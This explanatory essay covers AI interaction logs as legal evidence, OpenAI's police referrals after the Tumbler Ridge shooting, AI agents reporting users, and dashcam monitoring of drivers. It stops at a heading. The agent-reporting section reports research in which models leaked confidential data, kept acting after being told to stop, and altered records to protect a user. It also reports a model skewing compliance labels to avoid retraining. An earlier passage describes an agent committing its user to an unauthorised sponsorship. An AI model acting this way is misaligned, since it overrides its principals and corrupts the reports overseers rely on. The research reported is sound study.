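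Keeping the exact words lets a later reader disagree with an earlier one. This can help the person recorded, especially when an AI agent has acted in their name. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

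Yao proposes that courts use the full interaction log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from what its user authorised. A log with Heyneman's request but no message asking him to approve a sponsorship would support his account, while an entry that read only "user agreed to sponsor event" would count against him. Yao acknowledges that the wording may still be ambiguous, since a user can authorise broad outreach while intending only meetings.

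This design is also dangerous because the record is so complete. The San Francisco police, for instance, obtained far more from Google about Mark than the photographs Google had flagged. Anything an operator keeps to protect one user can also be searched for evidence against another, and a court may order the operator to keep chats it had meant to delete. Even if the operator stores the words without any judgement of them, anyone who holds them can run a new classifier over them years later, using a threshold that did not exist when the person typed them.

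### Keep the judgement with its grounds

Operators often keep a system's judgement about a person longer than the data behind it, as they do with drowsiness and dashcam alerts. The person then faces an accusation that nobody can check. An operator that keeps these judgements should therefore also keep whatever someone would need to check them.

The threshold is one such item. The Commission's rules use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, for someone fighting sleep. A system must warn at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", but a manufacturer may have it warn at level 7, "sleepy, no effort to keep awake". An entry reading "drowsy" could therefore mean different things in two cars that both follow the rules. The software version also matters because an update can change the result for the same steering or the same sentence. An expert can use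 a recorded version number to repeat the judgement only if the operator has kept the old version.

A record of this kind protects a person whom the system misjudged, if that person can obtain it. It can show that an alarm barely crossed the threshold, or that a reviewer dismissed the alarm. It can also help someone injured by a driver or user by showing what the operator knew and when.

Keeping the full record is also the most intrusive design. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, an operator that stored every alarm with its full grounds would build files on about 100,000 conversations in which nobody planned anything. A confidence figure can also do harm if a reader mistakes it for the probability of guilt. The case for keeping the full record is strongest when the operator has acted on the judgement, by closing an account or reporting someone, because the person affected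 then has something to contest. For alarms that a reviewer has dismissed, a count without names would be enough to measure the error rate.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act requires operators of AI systems it classes as high-risk to keep records, whereas the rule for drowsiness warnings requires deletion. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs. Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for a period suited to the system's purpose and of at least six months.

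None of these duties apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It probably includes software that scores lorry drivers for their employer, but probably not a general chatbot answering a question about medicine.

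The logging duties also do not apply to the drowsiness system in a car. The Act treats vehicle safety law separately, and the amended text applies only a few of the Act's articles to AI in products covered by that law. The logging articles are not among them. A carmaker therefore does not face one EU law that requires it to delete an alert and another that requires it to keep the same alert for six months.

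*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, lists three purposes for Article 12 logs: detecting risks, monitoring a system after it has gone on sale, and letting the deployer oversee its use. All three concern the system's behaviour, so a log could serve them and still be of little use to an employee who wants to know why the software marked her as distracted. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. People flagged by other kinds of system might also want this information.

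The details are left to standards. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. By June 2026 it had reached its final draft, while a European companion standard was still out for comment, as Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture*. The final ballot on 24970 opened on 28 August.

According to VDE, the 2025 draft calls for log entries during ordinary operation, when automated monitoring detects something, and when a human intervenes. Much of the required content concerns errors and how the system recovered from them. The draft includes user identities only where privacy permits and prescribes no format, so two operators could both follow it and keep very different records of the same person. Its table of contents, published in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), has headings for access by third parties, AI users and AI providers, but none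 for people who are merely recorded, such as a pedestrian in front of a dashcam.

### How a log's design limits what it can show

Engineers choose what a log will contain months or years in advance, with debugging, cost and speed in mind, according to a model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a set of exercises for people who handle electronic evidence. A log can therefore leave out much of what happened, although people tend to read it as if it were footage. For example, an agent might retrieve 400 passages and discard 380 before it answers, and the log might contain only the answer.

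Sampling is the easiest of these choices to misread. Suppose an operator logs one request in 100, chosen at random, and a prosecutor says that a user once asked about poisons. The log has a 99% chance of containing no entry for the request if the user made it, and a 100% chance if the user did not. The likelihood ratio of a missing entry is 0.99, so it is almost no evidence about whether the user asked. A missing entry is meaningful evidence only if someone has shown that the system would have recorded the event.

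The essay's fictional author says that this burden should fall on whoever relies on the gap, since that party chose the design and has the specification, but knows of no court decision that says so. This reasoning applies well to a company that says its agent never opened a file, but poorly to a driver who says that no alert sounded, because the driver didn't choose the design and doesn't have the specification. In the driver's case, it would be fairer to make the manufacturer or operator explain what the system records.

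Retention periods matter in the same way. A log deleted after 30 days cannot help someone accused after 60 days, whatever it contained.

Redaction can give the recorded person more control over whether their words are disclosed. An operator may replace a message with its hash, a short code calculated from the text. No one can calculate the text from the hash, but a user who has saved a copy of the message can choose to disclose it and show that it matches by hashing it again. This works less well for very short messages, because an investigator could hash likely guesses until one matched.

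The name of a field can contain a conclusion. The essay's example is "guardrail_triggered", which implies that there was a guardrail and that it worked as a trigger. A field called "threat_detected" that accepts only yes or no turns every borderline score into a finding, whereas "violence_score" at least shows the reader that a program produced a number. Records of human review raise the same problem. If the log stores a reviewer's name and approval time, but not when the case appeared on the screen, nobody can tell whether the reviewer considered it for ten minutes or two seconds.

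The essay opens with the claim that an agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence. Under questioning from a fictional tutor, the author narrows this to the claim that a log is evidence of conduct only as far as the operator has disclosed the log's design. The change is sensible, because an engineer may shorten a retention period to save on storage without having a lawsuit in mind. It also gives a defence lawyer reason to request the definitions of the log's fields, the history of the retention policy, and the sampling and redaction settings at the time, as well as the log itself.

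### One question about a medicine, recorded two ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long zopiclone, a sleeping pill, stays in the blood, and then whether an ordinary blood test would detect it. The chatbot gives a typical range and says that the answer depends on the test. A system that stores only its judgement might write:

> 14 March, 22:10. User plans to poison someone.

A neutral entry could read:

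> In a conversation from 22:10 to 22:13 on 14 March, the user of account 4471 asked how long zopiclone stays in the blood and whether an ordinary blood test detects it. The system gave a typical range and said it depends on the test. The user gave no reason and mentioned no other person. The full text is kept until 13 April.

Someone who reads the first entry will think the user mentioned a plan and a victim, but the conversation included neither. The entry doesn't name the drug or repeat the question. Without those details, a police officer can't check the entry and has to either believe it or ignore it, and the user can only deny it.

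A reader can conclude from the neutral entry that someone using that account wanted to know about zopiclone and blood tests that evening, but not why. If the user had a blood test at work the next morning, the appointment letter would fit the question and its timing. If the user's husband died two days later, a toxicologist would know which drug to look for, and the timing could become serious evidence. The neutral entry is therefore more useful for proving both guilt and innocence.

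It doesn't show how the operator assessed the exchange, though. A fuller record might add that the screening model scored the exchange 0.41 for poisoning against a threshold of 0.40, and that a reviewer dismissed the flag after four minutes. Those details would matter to the husband's family if they asked whether the company should have acted, and to an innocent user, who could point out how close the score was to the threshold and that a human had disagreed with it.

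Even the neutral entry involves some selection, because whoever wrote it chose to note that the user mentioned no other person. Until 13 April, a reader can check this claim against the full text. After that, the reader has to trust the summary.

### Records on the user's own computer

People can also run language models on their own computers, where no company holds the chats, but doing so may still leave records behind. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) ran ten prompts through each of three popular programs on Windows and Linux, then shut the machines down and searched their disks.

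The results depended heavily on the program. LM Studio, which has a graphical chat window, had saved every prompt and answer, with the time and the model used. Ollama had saved all the prompts typed at its command line but none of the answers, so an investigator would see the user's zopiclone question but not the model's reply. With llama.cpp, prompts typed as part of the launch command survived in the computer's command history, but the disk held no prompts from its interactive mode. An investigator might recover those from the computer's memory while the program was still running.

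LM Studio stores copies of documents that the user has shown to the model, and according to Murtuza these may remain after the user has deleted the chat or the originals. Investigators may also be able to recover the deleted chat files. Encrypting the whole disk would make both the copies and the chat files harder to recover.

Local records give the user more control, but they can be less convincing as evidence in the user's favour. Ollama's history is a plain text file in the user's own folder, so anyone with access to that folder could add or delete lines. If a user offers the file as proof of innocence, there is no operator's copy to check it against. For the same reason, a court should be careful when the file seems to show a crime and several people share the computer.

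Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of program may indicate technical skill and an awareness of how to avoid leaving traces. The choice is weak evidence of either, because the paper also describes llama.cpp as efficient enough to run on modest computers, which is an ordinary reason to choose it.

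## Deciding whether to report a person

When people run a language model on their own computers, no company reads their chats. When a company runs the model, its staff can read a conversation that the software has flagged, and they then have to decide whether to tell the police, tell someone else or keep quiet. An AI agent with access to email could also send a report by itself, before anyone at the company had read the conversation. OpenAI's staff refer some ChatGPT users to the police, but the company forbids its models to do so on their own initiative.

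### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Jesse Van Rootselaar was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a later Wall Street Journal report that she had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence and that OpenAI employees had discussed calling the police.

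The two sides describe the outcome of that discussion differently. The complaint alleges that the safety team urged management to notify the authorities and the company's leaders chose to close the account instead. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) mentions two recommendations to refer her to the Canadian police, both allegedly rejected. OpenAI says that it considered a referral but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required. Both accounts could be true if staff recommended a referral and a manager answered that the rule did not allow one.

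After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not detect. The company found the account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports 27 injured. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

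In June the attack was almost eight months away, so if "imminent" means "about to happen", a reviewer could have applied the word correctly and still left a real danger unreported. Without hindsight, the reviewers were looking at one of many flagged accounts, most of which probably belonged to people who would never hurt anyone, as in the earlier base-rate example.

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible and that, under the new criteria, it would refer the June account to the police. It promised to establish direct contacts with Canadian police forces and to review the thresholds in its automated systems regularly. It also said that it had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. The company did not say whether it had reviewed accounts it had already banned.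 When an operator lowers its threshold for reporting, some accounts it previously chose not to report will meet the new threshold, and it can find them only if it has kept the files.

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

### OpenAI's present rule and its referral numbers

TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's earlier rule, which allowed a referral for "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Since April 2026, OpenAI's published rule has been to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means or a time. Much still depends on how broadly reviewers interpret "imminent", which appears in both versions.

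Before a referral, OpenAI staff investigate the case in more depth and assess the risk with what the company calls structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The rule doesn't set out the criteria, so a crime writer can't tell how close a draft chapter comes to meeting them. In September 2026, Anthropic also had human reviewers assess an automated flag before it alerted the police to the woman who had allegedly threatened a sheriff's office in messages to Claude.

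OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, how many conversations they came from or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI did say that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories in support.

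One story concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The police held him for 54 days, and he left custody on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies he is guilty. His detention would have begun around 20 June, so OpenAI made the referral before the quarter it used the case to illustrate.

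For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests. The company therefore volunteered more referrals in three months than the number of times governments had asked it for content in the previous six. (It also sent NCMEC 126,597 reports about child abuse in those six months.)

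The key figure is the share of referrals in which the police find a real plan. If it were 7.5%, as in the earlier example, 200 referrals would include 15 real plans, and if it were 89%, as in that example's most favourable variation, they would include 178. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing this share. To calculate it, OpenAI would need the police to tell it what they found, which they may not always do.

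### Whether a company must warn anyone

Families of the dead and injured filed seven suits against OpenAI in a San Francisco federal court in April 2026. They accused the company of negligence and of selling a defective product that reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them. Thirty more suits followed in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school board then sued too. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied the duty central to their case to an AI company.

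Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and harm caused by the breach. OpenAI says it had no such duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company denying that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI has made a similar defence in Florida, where a woman is suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company also says in that case that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

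The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of the Supreme Court of California. A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, so a call to the police may not be enough.

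OpenAI has good reasons to resist the comparison with therapists. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and is trained to judge danger, whereas an AI company has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only as accounts. But the comparison is closer once a human reviewer has read the conversations and found them bad enough to justify a ban. The therapist's duty also depends on an identifiable victim, and a person planning to attack a school may not name one. OpenAI denies having such a duty, but its rule no longer requires a named target, so its voluntary practice is broader than the therapist's duty in that respect.

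The fuller text of OpenAI's motion became public on 7 December, after a judge had refused to keep most of the shooter's chats sealed. In it, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her. They may also help the families, because so many refusals suggest that the software repeatedly detected something wrong. The refusals don't show how much anyone at the company knew, since a refusal by the model is not the same as a warning to staff.

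The plaintiffs also claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to get. According to IT之家, OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, said she would switch to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. The same article cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and make 3D-printed guns.

The families would also have to show that a referral in June would have made a difference in February. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises an earlier motion, in which OpenAI argued that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials whose evidence matters are all in British Columbia. OpenAI apparently intends to ask what those people knew and did, and whether one more report would have changed their actions.

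A court that finds a duty to report will have to decide when that duty begins. If it begins when an employee reads a conversation, a company can reduce its liability by having employees read less. If it begins when software could have detected the danger, the company has a reason to scan everything and report whenever it is in doubt. The second rule might prevent an attack that the first would not, but it would also lead companies to report more harmless people to the police, such as novelists and frightened parents.

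Legislators have mostly imposed narrower duties. American law requires online providers to report child abuse material they become aware of, but not to search for it, and Canada has had a comparable reporting law since 2011. American federal law also allows but does not require a provider to disclose a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear that a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to direct suicidal users to crisis services, but does not require them to report those users.

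Tim Marple, who used to work on spotting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that mandatory reporting laws are needed because the company cannot be trusted to decide. The law professor Eric Goldman doubted that regulation would prevent such attacks, and worried that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. Child abuse reporting is an imperfect precedent for Marple's proposal, because possessing an abuse image is usually a crime in itself, while typing a sentence about shooting someone usually isn't. A law that punished only failures to report would encourage companies to report doubtful cases, and a reporting system can grow to 126,597 reports in six months.

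### When an AI agent reports someone by itself

Test results that Anthropic published in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4 drew wide attention to AI systems reporting people themselves. The testers put the model in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a computer's command line and told it to take initiative. It often locked users out of systems, or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one example it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration about a fictional company's plan to falsify safety data from a clinical trial. Ordinary chatbot users do not give the model those tools and instructions.

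*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), tested newer models from several companies. In one scenario, the founder of a failing start-up asks an agent on his laptop to tell investors that they will share $180,000. The company's accounts hold about $217,000, and he has paid himself $35,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him in some runs and refused in others. In one run, it sent the notices, then found a draft with instructions not to mention the higher figure. It passed facts from his files to the company's lawyer. He told it to stop acting, but it later warned investors while he was away.

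Here the person reported was the agent's own user, and the material came from his laptop. Lynch and colleagues think the agent should have refused to help any further. They point out that it could not take the message back and might have been wrong about him. They measured how often models altered the records to protect the founder, which several did in most runs, but not how often models leaked in this scenario.

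In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. It found test results suggesting that a new model was far easier to trick into misbehaving than the company was about to announce. It raised this with the team and then with the company's leaders, who reviewed the files and told it they were confident in the published result. After the launch, the employee who had run the tests resigned and the folder of results disappeared. Claude tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the email. It then gave a junior researcher the evidence, listed ways a human could get it out, and drafted a question for her to post in a channel shared with other companies. It also told her several times that she did not have to act, and warned her that she could lose her job.

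Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside without permission. Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did, for a total of nine in 260 runs, or about 3.5%. The researchers had searched for situations likely to produce leaks, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents leak information in real offices. It also excludes cases like the junior researcher's, in which a human sends the message. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never leaked could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

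Another experiment in the same work gives reason to doubt evaluative records. The researchers gave models transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The right answer was always no. When the prompt said that AIs labelled non-compliant would be trained to stop refusing, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt reversed the consequence, this fell to 16.7%. The researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and models from other companies made far fewer errors. They did not test labels about human users, but a system that has to choose between "threat" and "no threat", in a prompt that mentions the police, might also base its label partly on the consequences.

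OpenAI's and Anthropic's current rules both discourage models from reporting people unasked. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, forbids a model to pursue the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. Under the same rules, a model should refuse if a user asks for help with a crime. Under Anthropic's constitution, a similar document for Claude, the model should prefer cautious steps such as "raising concerns or declining to continue". In the January 2026 version, Anthropic also asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. Lynch and colleagues nevertheless found the constitution ambiguous about the laboratory scenario, because it also counts hiding important risks from the public among illegitimate uses of power.

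These rules protect a user's privacy less than they might seem to. They keep the model from emailing the police about a ChatGPT user who describes a plan for violence, but OpenAI's classifiers may flag the user's words, and its staff may send them to the police.

### An approved channel, or a confidence kept

*AIs as Whistleblowers*, a 2026 essay, proposes that AI companies give the systems they use internally an official channel for reporting misconduct and train them to use it. The proposal is meant for agents already doing work such as writing code or monitoring other systems, not software built to look for wrongdoers. In one example, an agent improving a training pipeline finds that its own user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and switched off the alerts. The agent sends the evidence to the company's internal channel without telling the user.

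The argument starts from the expectation that AI agents will do more and more of these companies' research. Human employees may no longer see enough of the work to notice a theft or a broken safety rule, and those who do notice may fear for their careers if they report it. An agent could tell its user about the problem instead, but the user may be the one causing it. The proposal builds on channels that already exist for people, such as OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which lets staff report concerns anonymously and limits who may see the reports.

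The author does not want an agent to report everything suspicious. If a colleague has removed three safety tests with the note "remove flaky tests", the agent should first check the project's history. In the author's example, the history shows that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, so the agent files no report. The example is sensible, and it shows why the setting matters, since an engineering team often has records that can confirm a harmless explanation, while a chatbot reading a stranger's question about poisons has no such records to check.

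The essay also lists objections to its own proposal. Agents may have less context and worse judgement than employees, and could bury true reports under an enormous number of false ones. Someone could plant evidence to ruin a colleague, and a company could sabotage the reporting channel. Just knowing that AI systems report people could make employees more suspicious. The author hopes to make AI whistleblowers at least as good as human ones, and wants companies to act on their reports as little as possible until someone has measured how reliable they are.

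Secrecy is harder to fix. To avoid warning a thief, the agent would sometimes continue the user's task while hiding its reasoning and recording its suspicions where the user can't see them. The author accepts that hidden workspaces may make an agent more dangerous if its own aims are bad, and would keep them open to the company's monitors. But they would also be hidden from an innocent user, who would have no chance to explain the change before the file reaches a reviewer.

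Anthropic has described whistleblowing by Claude as unintended. In the system card for Opus 4.7, which the essay quotes, the company says it saw this only in scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. It recommends against giving these models powerful tools in places where they may come across apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. That advice is awkward for a company that wants to use an agent in its accounts department, where such evidence may turn up at any time.

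Some people would rather have an assistant treat what a user says as a lawyer treats a client's confidences. People sometimes need to talk about something bad they have done or are tempted to do, and they are less likely to look for help if the listener may turn them in. Users also know what to expect from an assistant with a defined role and known limits, whereas one told to do whatever seems best has to decide each case anew. Confidentiality would also keep a few companies from having the power to decide which of their users' secrets reach the state.

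The comparison has limits. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality comes from law and professional rules, and a company can't create it by writing "you are a lawyer" in a prompt. The duty also has exceptions. American professional rules generally let lawyers reveal what they reasonably believe necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, and many professionals must report child abuse. An assistant that followed the lawyer's example could therefore report a planned shooting but keep quiet about the tax return. The most powerful person giving an AI orders may also be the head of the company that made it, and a perfectly discreet and obedient agent would be useful to an executive who wanted to take control of the company's systems in secret.

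This makes the lawyer's example more convincing for a personal assistant than for an agent that guards a laboratory's models. The assistant's user has come for help, often in private, whereas the laboratory can tell its employees in advance what the agent will report and to whom.

The essay's proposal is still mostly untested. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it, with an experiment on humans. Participants instructed a person or an AI to report the result of a die roll, and chose how much to prioritise profit over accuracy. Dishonest reports could cost a charity money. Another 300 people then saw the instructions and could spend their own money to flag one, which took away the cheat's gain and benefited the charity.

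Observers were more likely to flag an instruction the more unethical it was, whether it was given to a human or an AI. People gave worse instructions to the AI, so those instructions drew more flags, enough to cancel out the extra harm from delegating to AI. The experiment supports protecting human whistleblowers in organisations that use AI agents. It provides no evidence that an AI would be a good whistleblower, since every observer was human. The observers also saw the instruction itself, so they did not have to guess at a purpose from a fragment of conversation. And they paid for each flag, which gave them a reason to hold back that an AI system does not have unless someone builds it in.

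### From a flag to a report

An operator should first ask how bad the harm would be. A possible killing can justify breaking a confidence on weaker evidence than a possible theft can. But severity alone isn't enough to decide, because thrillers are usually about the worst crimes, and a rule based only on the harm described would flag the people who write them.

Imminence should affect how quickly the operator acts more than whether it acts. If an attack seems hours away, there may be no time for a second opinion. If it seems months away, the reviewers can look again next week, ask the user a question or seek expert advice. OpenAI has also given itself milder options than a ban. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account if this happens repeatedly. These steps cut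 off a dangerous user's access, but they also end the conversation in which an innocent user might have explained what they meant.

The evidence should include something besides alarming words. In the case of the financial analyst whose chats OpenAI reported to the FBI, that evidence was his text messages to a former girlfriend, which only the police had. An operator can at least send the whole conversation. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages. Without ChatGPT's replies, nobody can tell whether the farmer brought up a plan himself, was answering a question, or was writing a story with ChatGPT.

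A second reviewer should be able to catch the first reviewer's mistakes. OpenAI explains in its child safety figures that NCMEC reviews reports of child abuse material before sending them to the police. That review did not help Mark, the San Francisco father, whose photographs still reached a police investigator. For threats of violence, someone who knows how people talk about anger in therapy or fiction might be more useful than another general reviewer.

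An operator can also tell people other than the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house or whether the teenager has a story due for English class, and can start by talking to them. But some parents are the danger, and a parent who hears only that an account has closed may not realise how serious the case is. An agent inside a company has an equivalent choice between an internal channel and an outside regulator, though the internal channel is of little use if the suspect runs it.

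If there is time, the person being reported should have a chance to answer before the report goes out. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but an appeal can't undo a report already sent to the FBI. In an emergency the person has to answer later, which will be much more useful if the operator has kept an exact copy of what it sent, because the person's lawyer could compare that copy with the full conversation and show the police what was missing.

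## Using vehicle cameras and telematics against drivers

A driver's data often go to an employer or an insurer automatically, under a contract that was signed long before any trouble and that the driver may never have seen. By contrast, a chatbot user's words usually reach the police only if someone decides to send them.

### What each device captures, and who receives it

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the crash measurements in an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and most other people need consent or a court order to get them. The Act covers only the recorder, but modern vehicles store or send data in several other ways.

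Telematics systems send data on a vehicle's position, speed and handling during a drive. Haling writes that fleet systems often log position and speed every few seconds, along with each hard brake, sharp corner and impact. On heavy lorries they also record the driver's hours. Carmakers run their own systems, and insurers offer phone apps, which collect less detail, to drivers who sign up for a discount.

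An AI dashcam adds video and judgements about the driver. It films continuously but typically uploads only short clips, when the software detects an event or someone saves a clip by hand. New footage overwrites the rest within days or a few weeks. The surviving video is therefore mostly what the software selected, and footage of an hour of attentive driving before the alert may be gone.

| Device | What it stores | Who usually holds it | How others use it against a driver |
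|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Measurements from a few seconds around a crash | The vehicle's owner | Prosecution, injury claims |
| Carmaker's telematics | Measurements from every trip | The manufacturer and its data customers | Higher premiums, refusal of cover |
| Fleet telematics | Measurements, driver scorecards | The employer and the vendor | Discipline, injury claims |
| AI dashcam | Video clips, alerts such as "using a phone" | The employer and the vendor | Dismissal, injury claims |

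Fleets keep driver scorecards longer than almost any other record. According to Haling, they typically keep them for as long as the driver works there. A mistaken alert can therefore keep lowering a driver's score after the clip that would have shown the mistake is gone.

### Rodrigo Garcia and the phone alert

On 1 December 2024, Figueroa Tank Lines, a Californian haulage company, hired Rodrigo Garcia to drive fuel lorries. CDLLife's *Fired fuel truck driver sues over whistleblower retaliation, in-cab monitoring* gives his account of what followed. Within a few months he was reporting faulty equipment, and managers told him he was exaggerating. When he complained in June 2025 about pornographic calendars in the lorries, the managers laughed.

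In May 2025 the company installed cameras from Samsara, one of the largest vendors, facing both the road and the driver. Garcia says the company told drivers that the cameras were mainly for investigating accidents, were not normally active and would not be used for routine monitoring. He alleges that the software monitored drivers continuously and generated "distraction incidents" unrelated to any accident. Several people at the company could allegedly see the footage on a shared website, along with drivers' home addresses and licence numbers.

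On 1 August 2025 Garcia received a written warning for using a phone at the wheel and covering the in-cab camera. He refused to sign it, and three days later Figueroa dismissed him for using the phone. Bloomberg Tax's *Fired Trucker AI Monitoring Suit Adds Twist to Liability Debate* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, an alert from Samsara's system led to the dismissal.

Garcia sued both companies in state court in Contra Costa County. He says that Figueroa dismissed him because of his complaints, which would be unlawful retaliation, and that the monitoring invaded his privacy. The two press accounts don't mention whether he denies holding a phone. He could win the retaliation claim even if he was holding one, because an employer can use a true alert as a pretext. The best evidence of pretext may be how Figueroa handled alerts about other drivers. If it only spoke to colleagues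 who were caught on camera with phones, it would need to explain why it dismissed Garcia. The retaliation claim is much weaker if it dismissed all of them.

Garcia's claim against Samsara is more unusual. His lawyers argue that the vendor acted as Figueroa's agent because it "performed the traditional employer function of monitoring and evaluating employee performance". They say that Samsara "rendered evaluative judgments about employee conduct" as well as passing on raw data, and that Figueroa adopted those judgments when it dismissed him.

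Samsara says that it had no control over the dismissal, that it did not know about Garcia's complaints, and that its customers decide how to use the safety data. It filed a demurrer, which asks a court to throw out claims that would fail even if the alleged facts were true. The court scheduled a hearing for 26 June 2026, but the outcome does not appear to have been reported.

Samsara's argument that it didn't know about the complaints is a good answer to the retaliation claim, since a company can't punish someone for complaints it hasn't heard of. It is a weaker answer to the privacy claim, which concerns what Samsara's own cameras and software did.

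The nearest precedent is a hiring case, *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant says that Workday's screening software rejected him from more than 100 positions because of illegal bias. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports that the federal court decided such a vendor could be an employer's agent. The court considered whether employers had delegated one of their traditional functions to the software. A company that only sells a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would not be an agent. In June 2026, the court declined to dismiss most of the remaining claims, according to Butzel's *AI on the Layoff List*.

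An AI dashcam falls between the two. Unlike a spreadsheet, it picks out a moment and labels it as misconduct. But Mobley alleges that the software rejected him automatically, whereas a person at Figueroa decided to dismiss Garcia. *Mobley* also concerns discrimination law, so a Californian court need not apply its reasoning to retaliation. Colorado's legislators have written a test for discrimination claims under which a vendor shares liability only if its technology "materially influenced" the decision and the employer used it as the vendor intended. Under a rule like that, Samsara would be less likely to share liability if it sold the cameras for coaching drivers than if it advertised them as a way to justify dismissals.

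### How much a phone alert proves

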